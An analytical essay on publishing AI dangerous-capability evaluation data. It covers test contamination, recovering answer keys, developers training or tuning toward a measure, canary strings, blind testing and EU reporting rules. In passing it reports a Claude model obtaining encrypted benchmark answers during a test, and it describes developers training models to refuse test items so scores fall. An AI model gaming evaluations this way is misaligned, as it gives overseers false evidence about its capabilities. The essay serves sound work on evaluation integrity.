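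Supporters of publishing scores can reply that scores without content add little to what people can already learn from public models. An attacker can ask a public model a question and read the answer, which is far more useful than learning that some model passed an unidentified item. Models are also already known to be capable in this field. SecureBio announced in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions matched to their own specialities.

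Withholding data can also do harm. Lewis and colleagues describe two papers about what seemed to be a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins could not neutralise. The researchers withheld its genetic sequence for safety, which limited how many groups could work on a treatment. When other laboratories obtained samples of the bacterium, their results contradicted the claim about antitoxins. Secrecy had made the error harder to find, although in this case the error exaggerated the danger.

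There is a strong case for caution about releasing reference answers, correct responses and transcripts, which contain the kind of detail that Esvelt worries about. The case is weak for scores with broad topic labels and opaque identifiers, as long as they don't show which model's safeguards fail at which step.

Neither side has much direct evidence. None of these works reports a case where published evaluation results helped an attacker or withholding them stopped one. The lack of known cases is only slightly reassuring, because developers have rarely published per-item results and attackers seldom explain how they chose their methods. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that legal limits, classified data and information hazards also make it difficult to assess how much AI in general adds to biological and chemical risks.

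Marshall and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which mid-2025 AI models gave novices no statistically significant overall help with virology-related laboratory work. If models help so little, knowing which one is best can't help much either. But the trial had limited statistical power, there were signs that the models helped with some steps, and models have become much more capable since. Researchers could test the effect of publishing scores more directly by giving two groups of novices the same models and the same harmless laboratory project, showing only one group the per-item scores, and comparing how far each group gets.

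## Judging whether release would spoil the test

Publishing even a harmless item can spoil it as a test. If later models have seen the bread question and its answer in training, a correct reply no longer shows that they can work out why dough fails to rise. The presence of test items or answers in a model's training data is called contamination, and it makes the model's score misleading.

Spoilt items are expensive to replace. In a comment on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (abstractapplic, 2025), a METR researcher wrote that METR had already spent more than $150,000 just on timing people as they did its tasks.

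### Four routes and the fields that open them

| Route | What happens | Fields that open it |
|---|---|---|
| Item text enters training data | A developer's web crawler collects the items | Item text, and any response, transcript or grader's reason that repeats it |
| Readers recover the answers | Someone rebuilds the answer key from published results | Responses shown with their scores, transcripts, grader's reasons |
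| Developers train for the topics | A developer makes practice tasks like those in the test | Task descriptions, narrow topic labels, example items |
| Developers tune to feedback | A developer keeps the changes that move the score in the direction it wants | Repeated scores, even aggregate ones; item scores make it faster |

A single copy of a test in the training data can affect a model. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models on web text mixed with varying numbers of copies of MATH, a set of mathematics problems. With one copy, the models' prediction error fell below the lowest error that the researchers estimated training on clean text could reach. Their largest model had 344 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of a leading model, so the effect on leading models could be larger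 or smaller.

Developers can also make contamination worse by accident when they filter their data for quality. *Gaperon* (2025), which describes a family of English and French models, reports hiding 35 documents of test items among about 100,000 web documents and ranking them all with four quality filters. One widely used filter placed test items near the top. If a developer keeps only that filter's top 5% of documents, a leaked item stays in while 95% of the other text is removed, so the item's share of the training data becomes about 20 times larger.

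Keeping some items secret doesn't fully protect them if the developer publishes others. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) found that training on duplicates of some items in a test improved performance on held-out items from the same test. A developer that releases 20 of 100 similar questions may therefore make the other 80 easier for later models.

A model with web access can look up published answers during the test, even if its training data didn't include them. According to NIST, models' performance fell by about 15% when the evaluation company Scale AI blocked a website that hosts many tests.

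### Recovering an answer key

Publishing a model's response to a multiple-choice item reveals the answer if the response is marked correct. Suppose a developer publishes ten models' choices on a four-option question and marks each one right or wrong. If each model independently had a 60% chance of being right, the chance that all ten were wrong would be 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.01%. So there would be about a 99.99% chance that the published results included the correct answer, marked as such.

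Wrong responses also help a reader work out the answer key, because each one rules out an option. Three different wrong choices on a four-option question leave only the right one. Elimination works badly on SecureBio's virology questions, where the model has to pick out every true statement. With ten statements there are 1,024 possible selections, and a wrong response rules out only one of them, though a correct response still reveals the full answer.

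Real models' errors are correlated. Developers train their models on much of the same text, and the models pick up similar gaps and habits, such as the preference for particular animals that OpenEval found on its deduction test. Suppose that 60 of 100 questions are easy, with a 90% chance of success for each model, and 40 are hard, with a 15% chance. The average is still 60%. Ten models' results would almost certainly reveal all 60 easy answers, but only about 32 of the 40 hard ones. The other eight or so would stay secret, and hard questions are the most useful for testing later models.

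Repeated attempts by one model are also correlated. On tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third, failed on every attempt at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt were an independent coin toss, six attempts would include at least one pass on 98% of the tasks, but the true share is about two-thirds. Correlation therefore slows the leak of an answer key, but a developer can't rely on it to protect the key when most models pass most items.

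How much a reader learns depends on which fields appear together:

| Published for a four-option item | What a reader learns about the answer |
|---|---|
| A response marked right | The answer |
| A response marked wrong | One option to rule out |
| Item text and scores, but no responses | Which models to ask |
| A score under an opaque identifier | Nothing |

Anyone who has the text of an item can ask it of a public model that passed it, so withholding responses doesn't protect the answer to a published question for long. Nobody can train a model to pass item 7 just from knowing that model A passed it and model B failed it, without the item's text.

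Correct responses to open-answer items reveal the answer, and so do graders' reasons for their scores. In a hacking task, the transcript of a successful run contains the secret string. The test's makers can generate a new string for every run, but the transcript still shows how to reach it.

### Tuning to repeated feedback

A developer can adapt to a secret test without reading any of it if the evaluator keeps returning results. Imagine a test with 100 four-option questions. Someone who receives a mark for each item could work out the whole answer key in three submissions by answering A to every question, then B, then C. Someone who receives only the total could work it out in up to about 200 submissions by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the total went up or down.

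Developers are unlikely to do anything so crude, but the same information can still leak gradually if they test dozens of interim versions of a model and keep the training changes that improve the result. In a dangerous capability evaluation, a lower score may count as an improvement, so a change that taught the model to refuse those 100 questions, but not similar ones from real users, would look like a success.

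Publishing item scores once, after a model's release, gives the developer only one round of feedback. Frequent private feedback during development is a bigger risk, so an evaluator should limit the number of tests or use separate items for development. METR chooses its tools and fixes spurious failures on a small development set, then measures the model on a larger test set.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

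The best-documented recent case of a spoilt test is SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI had used to assess dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for abandoning it in February.

The first was bad grading. Progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, or about 82. Some tests required details that the task description never mentioned, such as a particular function name. If a model that relied only on the descriptions could not solve any of those 82 tasks, its highest possible score on the full set would be 83.6%.

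The other reason was contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required an "edit_only" parameter, which the task description didn't ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django, the software involved, had added this parameter around version 4.1.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns, to see what they remembered. Because GPT-5 could see the answers, another model checked the strongest cases to confirm that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. Each of the three models could reproduce the human programmers' fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task after receiving only its identifier.

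This is strong evidence that public answers spoil a test, but weak evidence that publishing item scores does. The bug reports and fixes were on public code-sharing sites before anyone turned them into a test, and many developers train their models on data from those sites. OpenAI didn't measure whether the published results of other models had made the problem worse. The Gemini example does support using opaque identifiers, because SWE-bench identifiers contain the project's name and a number that points to the original code change.

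OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, although it also found some contamination there. The cases were rarer and milder, and no model reproduced a complete fix. For the longer term, OpenAI wants more tests with privately written items.

### Training for METR's measure

*How to game the METR plot*, posted in December 2025, argues that METR's published descriptions of its mostly secret tasks are enough for a developer to train for the measure. During 2025 the leading models had time horizons between one and four hours, and METR's data had only 14 tasks of that length. Most of the tasks METR described in or near that range involved hacking contests or machine learning. A developer could generate similar practice tasks or buy them from a data supplier, and passing one or two more of the 14 would noticeably lengthen the estimated horizon. The post says developers already train heavily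 on these skills for commercial reasons, which would have the same effect, but it doesn't accuse them of training for the measure on purpose.

METR staff replied in the comments. One, speaking personally, tried a very different curve and got the same exponential trend, and the critic largely accepted that the choice of curve didn't matter. A co-author of the original paper disagreed with some of the post but ranked the limited number and distribution of tasks among the main reasons for caution. The follow-up note, METR (2026), adds that a developer can train models on any task a program can grade, so it is hard to write gradable tasks that don't overestimate how well models do real work.

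None of this rules out gaming, and neither does METR's later comparison of public and private tasks. That comparison tests whether models have seen particular tasks, and most time horizons hardly changed. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon did change a lot, but METR (2026) ran simple checks and found no sign that it had memorised the public research tasks. However, a developer that trained for the published topics would improve on the private tasks too, because the published descriptions cover many of them. A better test would compare tasks METR has described with new ones on topics it has never mentioned.

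Training on a test's topics differs from memorising its answers because it can produce real ability. A model that has practised on hundreds of hacking contests is better at hacking, and a safety assessment should count that. But the score misleads readers who treat it as a measure of ability on long tasks in general.

A developer that wants a low score could do the opposite and hold back training on the described topics. According to the post, Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed every task in the two-to-four-hour range. There were only six, mostly hacking contests, and the critic suspects that Anthropic had been careful about teaching hacking skills. This is speculation, and if Anthropic did hold back such training, doing so may have made the model safer. But a developer that avoided only the exact kinds of task in the test, and trained on closely related ones, would get a low score without making its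 model much safer.

### What contamination does to a safety claim

Contamination usually raises a score, which is an error on the cautious side when a developer claims that its model lacks an ability. A model that scores 20% after training on some of the answers would probably have scored no higher without them.

The damage is to comparisons over time. Suppose a developer tests a model on 100 items, publishes 20 of them and then tests its successor:

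| | 20 published items | 80 held-out items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 6 passes | 24 passes | 30% |
| Later model | 20 passes | 32 passes | 52% |

The total rises by 22 percentage points, but the score on the held-out items rises only from 30% to 40%. If the threshold for concern is 50%, the later model appears to cross it partly because it has seen the answers. The developer might add costly safeguards it doesn't need. It might also start blaming contamination whenever a score is too high, even when the danger is real. To separate real improvement from contamination, an outsider needs item scores and a record of when each item became public.

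Like other false passes, contamination can also hide progress if it inflated only the earlier model's score.

Contamination usually raises scores, but it can lower them if a developer that knows the items trains its model to refuse them or answer them badly. The developer could do this without meaning to deceive anyone, for instance by adding the test questions to a set of requests the model should decline. The score would then fall by more than the model's usefulness to an attacker, who would word the request differently. Keeping the items from the developer being tested can therefore matter as much as keeping them from the public.

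### Marker strings and encryption

Test makers can put a unique code, called a marker string or canary string, in every file so that developers can find those files and remove them from their training data. The practice spread from BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. *Recent Advances in Large Language Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out that the string works only if developers know about it and act on it, so it doesn't stop a developer that wants to train on the test.

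Markers meant to keep test items out of training data have an unimpressive record so far. According to *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, GPT-4, several Claude models and Gemini 3 Pro could reproduce the BIG-Bench marker. That doesn't prove that these models trained on the test items, because the marker also appears in blog posts about evaluations. Google has confirmed that it doesn't filter by marker and uses other methods to remove test material. A developer could defend that choice, since the marker is lost when someone copies a question into a forum post, but outsiders can't check how well the other methods work.

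Markers can also reveal leaks. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, attaches its marker to every unpublished item. The test's maintainers search a model's output for the exact marker, then for near matches in case the model gets a character wrong or leaves one out. If a model reproduces the marker although its developer never had access to the test's public files, the maintainers conclude that the private items have leaked. However, the public files contain the same marker, and few developers could prove that no copy of those files reached their training data. A separate marker for the private items would give clearer evidence of a leak.

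Marker strings take almost no effort to add, so a developer that publishes responses or transcripts should put one in every file, but it shouldn't rely on them to keep items out of training.

Encryption keeps crawlers from reading the files. METR stores the solutions to its public research tasks in compressed archives for a similar reason, and asks people not to train on the tasks and to report any readable copies they find. If the password is public, encryption protects the files only from automatic collection. A capable agent can use the password to decrypt them, as a person would, and Anthropic reported in 2026 that a Claude model had obtained encrypted answers to BrowseComp during a test. Encryption with a secret key is much safer, but then the public can't read the files.

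### Held-out, fresh and retired items

Held-out items, which are kept secret so that later models can still be tested on them, are the most direct protection, but they work only if there are enough of them. In 2025 METR classed 32 of its longer software tasks as fully private. The writer abstractapplic, who had contributed one task, repeated METR's forecast using only those 32, and the date for month-long tasks moved to 2039. METR staff replied that cutting the number of tasks from 170 to 32 widens the error bars about 2.3 times, and that removing all the very short tasks, the only ones early models can pass, widens them another threefold. With the short private tasks restored, the forecast returned to about 2030.

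Secrecy is also hard to verify. The label "fully private" means only that METR knows of no leak. abstractapplic notes that a contributor could have reused a task's idea elsewhere, or posted a solution, without METR finding out. When the evaluator runs a model on someone else's computers, the host may keep a copy of the items, so METR uses only hosts that don't retain data when it runs private tasks on open-source models.

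Fresh items avoid the problem of old leaks, since a model can't have trained on a question before it was written. But *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) lists several gaps in this defence. Outsiders have to trust a developer's word about when its training data ends, and later rounds of training blur that date. Fresh questions also don't stop a model from finding the answers during the test, since they could be online the same day they are written. And new items may be worse, because nobody has yet checked that they measure what they should. To compare models over time, an evaluator needs some secret items that stay in every version.

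Delayed release avoids most of these problems. Once a developer stops using a test, it can publish the items, responses and grades, and outsiders can check old safety claims in full. The developer has to wait until every successor test with similar items is also out of use, because publishing near-duplicates of those items would spoil it. Hazardous content may never become safe to publish. Delay also weakens oversight, because models improve so quickly that a mistake discovered two years later may concern a model that nobody uses any more. Delayed release is therefore better for finding out whether a developer's methods are reliable than for deciding whether its newest model is safe.

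### NIST's blind tests

In sequestered testing, a neutral organisation holds the items and runs the models, so developers never see the test. NIST (2026) launched such a programme, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, in July. Outside organisations supply unpublished data and a task, and developers volunteer their models. NIST publishes each model's name and its scores on each dataset and task, with a measure of uncertainty.

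The programme is still small. It began with three tests and the results of one model, though NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tests. NIST's *FAQs* lists quantum dots, genomics data and events in videos as the first subjects, so the programme doesn't yet test dangerous capabilities. NIST promises there to protect data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive but not secret material. It also warns that results on so few datasets may not carry over to new ones.

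This arrangement closes most routes to contamination, as long as NIST limits how often a developer can retest. It also keeps the test from being tuned to one company's model. But the planned public results are broken down only by task, so outsiders can't re-score responses, estimate item difficulty or look for missing items, and have to trust NIST to do so. NIST is easier to trust than a developer that grades itself because it has no product to defend, but it can still write a faulty answer key.

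### How much has to stay secret

In *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, the OpenEval researchers argue that contamination is harder to prevent and detect when nobody knows which items exist or who has used them. If the items are public, developers can find them in their training data and remove them. Published responses also help outsiders investigate a suspicious score or check a developer's claim that it has cleaned its data. The researchers accept held-out items, verified access and delayed release as safeguards.

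Their argument about removal depends on developers' goodwill, and the history of marker strings gives little reason to rely on that goodwill. Outsiders usually can't inspect the training data to check whether a developer kept its promise. *Benchmark Contamination* notes that the methods for detecting most types of contamination need either access to the training data or an assumption about how models memorise text. Keeping items out of training data is therefore safer than looking for them afterwards.

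The argument about investigation is stronger, and investigation doesn't require publishing most of the items. METR compared models' results on public and private tasks using scores and a label marking each task as public or private. An outsider could do the same for a biological test with 100 secret questions and 10 published ones if the score for each question were released under an opaque identifier. A model that did far better on the 10 published questions than on equally difficult secret ones would deserve a closer look.

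For most dangerous capability evaluations, the risk of spoiling the test justifies keeping most item texts, answers, responses and transcripts secret while the test is in use, but not withholding per-item scores. A developer that publishes only a total and cites contamination should have to explain how knowing which items a model passed or failed would help anyone train a model.

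## Designing a partial public release

A developer that decides not to publish full records can still publish much more than a total. The options form five levels, each adding to the one before.

| Level | Contents | Can outsiders re-score? | Estimate difficulty? | Find omissions? | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Aggregate score only | No | No | No | Almost none |
| 2 | Score matrix with opaque identifiers | Only under a different rule for attempts | Yes, with enough models | Partly: they see which codes are missing | Keeping identifiers consistent |
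| 3 | Coarse topic, difficulty and failure codes added | Partly: they can recount refusals and cut-off runs | Yes, for each group too | Yes: they also see whether the gaps cluster | Classifying failures; small groups can identify items |
| 4 | Redacted examples added | As level 3, with a rough look at the grading | Yes | Yes | Hazard review; published items are used up |
| 5 | Full records | Yes | Yes | Yes | Misuse, contamination, leaked passwords, most labour |

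Outsiders can find omissions only if the developer also publishes the full list of the test's item identifiers. Developers can also mix the levels. The STREAM standard, for instance, calls for an example item but not for item scores.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) shows the limits of level 1. It applies the time-horizon formula to other organisations' tests. When METR had a model's scores for individual tasks, it could estimate both the horizon and the slope of the model's curve. Most public tests came with only an overall percentage, so METR had to assume a slope of about 0.6, the average from its own tasks.

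An aggregate score can still show a broad trend. *How to game the METR plot* recovered the steady growth in time horizons from overall accuracy and an assumed slope of 0.7. But that calculation gives models with the same overall accuracy the same horizon, even if one of them fails the short tasks and passes the long ones, and a safety assessor would want to know about such a model.

### What each row should record

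A usable release has a row for every attempt, and a row for every item the developer didn't run. This invented extract is from a level 3 release:

| Item | Attempt | Topic | Difficulty | Score | Reason code | Settings | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K7Q2 | 1 | Laboratory methods | Medium | 0 | Wrong answer | A | 2.1 |
| K7Q2 | 2 | Laboratory methods | Medium | 1 | | A | 2.1 |
| M4XD | 1 | Data analysis | Hard | 0 | Refused | A | 2.1 |
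| M4XD | 2 | Data analysis | Hard | | Tool crashed | A | 2.1 |
| R9TB | | Data analysis | Hard | | Not run: reference solution fails | | |

The blank scores should stay blank, because software can easily turn them into failures. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared format for evaluation results and several programs that convert existing logs into it. One of them records a 0 when it finds no number. In a dangerous capability evaluation, a 0 entered this way would make the model look safer than the evidence shows.

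Reason codes also help outsiders spot a broken test. Batzner and colleagues reran some older results from HELM, a set of tests from Stanford University. One model had officially scored zero on a reasoning test because its recorded responses were blank. The model had begun each answer with a line break, which the software treated as a signal to stop. When the researchers ran the model themselves, it scored low but above zero. A code for blank responses would have exposed the fault.

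The letter A in the extract refers to a note on the test settings. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers who want better reporting of evaluations, lists what such a note should cover: how the software samples the model's words, the reasoning budget, the output limit, the testing program and its version, the handling of long contexts, the exact test set and the number of attempts. For a dangerous capability evaluation, the note should also describe the state of the safeguards. These details can change a score a lot. One version of Meta's LLaMA scored 63.7 on the MMLU exam with one testing program and 48.8 with another.

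Developers often leave out the settings needed to reproduce their results. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined about 100,000 published results, mostly from general tests, and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed for reproduction. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported a result, the outside parties had provided 16.6% of these settings and the developers had provided none.

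The grader's version number is useful only with a list of what changed between versions. The release rules in *ClawProBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on workplace-style tasks, include a public log of grader repairs, altered tasks and retired tasks. Developers also have to keep the data current. Two readers of *How to game the METR plot* asked METR to update its public results file so they could check the argument themselves.

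### Choosing the identifiers

An opaque identifier can be a random code such as K7Q2, with a secret list that links each code to an item. If several developers use the same test, its maker should assign the codes and send them with the items, so that outsiders can compare the developers' results item by item. If an item's wording changes, it needs a new code and a note of the old one.

Numbering items by their position is risky. Batzner and colleagues compared official and new results on a HELM test in which models match product listings. The two sets used the same 1,000 item numbers, but every number referred to a different item in each set. An update to a common data library had changed the order of the rows, so the same random draw picked different products. Anyone who matched the results by number would have compared answers to different questions.

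The researchers' format can also store a hash of each item's prompt and reference answer. This works well for public tests but is unsafe for secret ones, because someone who has the exact text of a four-option question can hash it with each possible answer and see which hash matches. A computer could check even 1,024 possible answers in less than a second. Using a random code instead, or a hash that includes a secret key, avoids this problem.

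Every run needs its own identifier. In the EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary*, one reviewer of the format asked whether two runs of the same model with different settings would share one, and another said they would not.

### How outsiders can undo the codes

Opaque identifiers hide much less if outsiders have a copy of the test. They can run the same public models on it and match each item's pattern of passes and failures to the published columns. If ten models' results were independent coin tosses, about 91% of the items in a 100-item test would have a unique pattern. The real share would be lower because models tend to pass and fail the same items, and their results vary from run to run.

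Readers without a copy of the test can still identify an item if its category is small. If a test has one question on a particular technique and that topic label appears once in the table, readers can tell which code belongs to the question. Combining labels makes this more likely. Five topics, three difficulty bands and two answer formats give 30 combinations, and if 100 items were spread over them at random, about three or four would contain a single item. A developer should therefore set a minimum group size, such as ten items, for every combination of labels it publishes, and merge any smaller groups.

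Anonymity is weaker when the list of tasks is short. METR's time-horizon data included 14 tasks in the one-to-four-hour range. A critic of the time horizons could not tell exactly which of the tasks METR had described were those 14, but pointed out that there were few enough candidates to consider them all.

Other fields can also identify an item. The exact length of a prompt may match only one item in a leaked copy of the test, so the developer should round the length or leave it out. The developer should also sort the rows by code, because their original order may follow the order of the test.

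A successful match usually does limited harm, since anyone who has the question can already ask a public model. It does more harm if the model isn't public, or if the developer was trying not to draw attention to the topic. This risk is a good reason to take these precautions but a weak reason to withhold the score matrix.

### Drawing the examples

A developer that picks its own examples can choose ones that make the test look harder or the grading look better. To prevent this, it can publish the list of item codes first, then select from the list using a number nobody could have known in advance, such as the next national lottery draw. If a hazard reviewer rejects an item, the developer takes the next one drawn and reports how many it skipped. Drawing separately from the passes, wrong answers and refusals ensures that each kind appears.

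A few examples are not enough to check the grading. In the bread test, the grader had wrongly rejected five of the 53 failures. Five randomly chosen failures would include at least one of these mistakes only 40% of the time, and ten would do so 66% of the time. Redaction makes the mistakes even harder to spot, since it may remove the details that reveal them.

### Every Eval Ever and OpenEval

Every Eval Ever is the most developed format for publishing such data. It dates from February 2026, according to the EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*. By May its public database held more than 200,000 aggregate results, but none of the 25 most common tests in it measures a dangerous capability.

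Each run has a main file, which records who ran the test, which model they used, the settings and the scores. An optional second file has a line for each item, with the prompt, reference answer, response and score. For an agent task, that line contains the full exchange of messages and tool calls. Converters can produce both files from the logs of common testing programs HELM, lm-evaluation-harness and the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect AI.

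The per-item file fits level 5 well but the lower levels badly. Every line must have one field for the prompt and reference answer, one for the response or message log, and one for the answer the software extracted. A developer with secret items would have to write something like "withheld" in each. A program that calculated the usual hash from those placeholders would then give every item the same hash, making them all look like the same question. Contributors can't add new top-level fields, but the existing optional ones can hold topic and reason codes.

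The main file can also state the number of lines in the per-item file and its checksum, which is a hash of the whole file. A developer that published these and kept the per-item file private would commit itself to records it could later deposit in confidence. At present, though, the validation software checks that every file a record mentions is present.

Contributors can mark a record as retracted but cannot remove it. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* compares this control to Wikipedia's. The control prevents quiet edits, but it would also keep a hazardous answer online if someone uploaded it by mistake.

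OpenEval, the archive described earlier, is organised by item instead of by run. Each entry contains a question and all the models' responses to it, which suits item statistics. Every Eval Ever is more convenient for a developer reporting on one new model. OpenEval is even less suited to secret tests than Every Eval Ever because its question field can't be empty. It builds item codes from the test's name, the upload time and a position number, so two developers who separately uploaded the same secret item would probably get different codes. OpenEval's website offers converters for HELM and OpenLLM results but doesn't mention one for Inspect AI.

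*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* accepts held-out items and verified access in principle, so these are gaps in the software more than disagreements about policy. To handle restricted content, both formats would need a standard way to mark a field as withheld and say why, identifiers supplied by the test's maker, and a procedure for deleting hazardous text that leaves a public note of the deletion.

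### A worked decision

Suppose an invented developer, Larch, has tested a new model on three evaluations:

- 40 public hacking tasks with solutions online, five attempts each
- 300 secret multiple-choice questions on virology from an outside test maker, three attempts each
- 60 private agent tasks in software and AI research, which take a person between half an hour and several days, six attempts each

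For the hacking tasks, Larch should choose level 5 and use the tasks' public names. Opaque codes would only make the data harder to use, and withholding the questions would protect nothing. The remaining risk is in the transcripts. *Soei* (2026), a study of records kept by AI coding agents, found text resembling passwords or access keys in 16 of one programmer's 45 sessions. Of the 1,326 affected records, 44 were human prompts and the rest were the agents' own messages and commands, so Larch has to scan the whole transcript. If the scan or a reviewer finds an unfixed flaw in real software, Larch should withhold that transcript until users have had time to install a fix. Level 3 would be safer for any tasks where the model's methods go well beyond the published solutions.

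Level 3 is right for the virology quiz because the item scores would let outsiders study how difficult the questions are and recount refusals, while the questions, answers and responses stay secret. The quiz has four topics, with 120, 95, 79 and 6 questions. Larch merges the smallest topic into a broader group so that nobody can single out those 6 questions. It publishes item scores only from the run with safeguards off, because scores from a run with safeguards on would show where the safeguards fail.

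Before release, Larch can give a virologist 20 of the questions, their 20 codes in random order and everything else it plans to publish, and ask the virologist to match each question to its code. Someone guessing would get one right on average, and five or more only about once in 270 tries. If the virologist gets five or more right, Larch should remove the topic labels and drop to level 2. It could move up to level 4 or 5 once the test maker has retired the quiz and specialists have judged the content safe.

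For the agent tasks, Larch should choose level 4. A few tasks can shift the result of a 60-task test, so outsiders need to see what the tasks are like. METR has gone further and made about 15% of its tasks public. Larch draws three of its 60 tasks and publishes a redacted transcript for each. It sorts the tasks into three bands by length but not by topic, because adding four topics would create 12 groups averaging five tasks each. If later models improve much faster on tasks that resemble the published ones, Larch should stop adding examples. If it replaces the whole set, it can consider releasing the old tasks in full.

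None of this requires running the model again. The 21,730 agent runs by Kapoor and colleagues give a rough basis for estimating the work. They produced 2.5 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. That is about 115,000 tokens per run, or 0.46 MB of text at four characters per token. A person reading 250 words a minute would need almost six hours for one transcript. The count may include text repeated from one step to the next, which would make this estimate too high, but long tasks can produce far longer transcripts.

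| Evaluation | Level | Release | Size | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks | 5 | 200 transcripts | 92 MB | 24 hours |
| Virology quiz | 3 | 900 rows | 0.2 MB | 8 hours |
| Agent tasks | 4 | 360 rows, 3 transcripts | 1.5 MB | 17 hours |

For the hacking tasks, the table assumes that the scan flags the same share of transcripts as in *Soei* and that a person spends 20 minutes on each flagged transcript. The figure for the quiz allows one minute to check the reason code for each of 500 failures. The figure for the agent tasks covers reading the three transcripts in full. The estimates leave out specialist hazard review and the work of setting up identifiers and software.

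They also assume that Larch has already classified the failed agent runs, which is realistic for a careful evaluator. METR makes about 1,000 runs for each model and has several people check any that look like cheating, and the whole evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks. Storage costs little at every level. But if Larch published all 360 agent transcripts, reading them first would take about 2,000 hours, more than a year of one person's work.

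## What regulators and official standards ask for

Larch's releases would all be voluntary, because the main EU and US rules would not require it to publish a score for each item. The strongest duty of this kind is in the EU, where developers that sign a voluntary code agree to send the regulator a random sample of records from each relevant test.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models are advanced enough to pose what the law calls systemic risk. The Code of Practice sets out one way to meet them. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the one that covers dangerous capability evaluations. Meta is not on the list. Companies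 that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that they do. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues state in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

Under Measure 7.3 of the *Safety & Security Chapter* (cited here from the Future of Life Institute's web copy of the official text), a signatory sends a model report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The report must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, with a description of the tasks, scoring and elicitation. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs, such as responses or transcripts, from each relevant evaluation, and any other transcript that matters a lot to understanding a risk. The AI Office can ask for a larger random sample later.

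The public gets much less:

| | AI Office | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation results | All relevant results | High-level description |
| Inputs and outputs | Five or more random samples per relevant evaluation, and more on request | None required |
| Permitted removals | Only what national security law requires | Whatever would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information |

Signatories must publish even a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can skip it for a model that qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one. EU confidentiality rules protect what the AI Office receives, so outsiders can't re-score the samples.

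The Code's glossary doesn't define "all results", so it is unclear whether the term includes the score on each item. A signatory could argue that it means only the total for each evaluation, since the Code deals with individual records separately, through the samples. The AI Office could reply that nobody can properly understand a total without knowing which items the model passed. The AI Office would lose little by explicitly asking for a score matrix, which is small and easy to send.

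The timing also weakens the duty. A signatory normally delivers its model report by the day it puts the model on the market. If the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith, it can deliver the report up to 15 business days later, and the interim report it files in the meantime doesn't have to include the samples. A model could therefore be on the market for three weeks before the regulator sees any samples.

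Under Measure 10.1, signatories keep a detailed description of their evaluations, including the results, for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. A developer that kept this description but deleted the raw transcripts could not provide a larger sample if the AI Office asked for one.

### What five samples can catch

If Larch signed the Code, it would have to send the AI Office at least 15 of the 1,460 records from its three evaluations, or about 1%.

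If a fault affects a share p of the records in an evaluation, the chance that a random sample of n records includes at least one affected record is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Share of records with the fault | Chance that 5 samples include one | Chance that 29 samples include one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 25% | 299 |
| 5% | 23% | 77% | 59 |
| 10% | 41% | 95% | 29 |
| 25% | 76% | over 99% | 11 |
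| 50% | 97% | over 99% | 5 |

The formula treats each draw as independent, so it slightly overestimates how many samples a short test needs. If ten of 100 records are faulty, 25 samples give a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Five samples will usually reveal a fault that affects most of a test. If a developer forgot to give the model its tools or set the output limit far too low, any one transcript might show it. One model in UK AISI's hacking study refused to engage with the task in about 30% of its attempts, and five random transcripts from that model would include at least one refusal 83% of the time. But five clean samples are weak evidence that the rest of the records are clean. Even if 45% of a developer's records were faulty, five random samples would all be clean about 5% of the time.

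Grading errors are usually rarer than that, and harder to recognise. Five random records from the bread test would include at least one of its five grading mistakes only 23% of the time. A sample of inputs and outputs may also leave out the reference answer or the grader's reason, so the reader might miss a mistake in it. If a reader recognises only half of the faults, a fault in 10% of records is as hard to find as one in 5%, and the reader needs 59 samples instead of 29 for a 95% chance of finding it.

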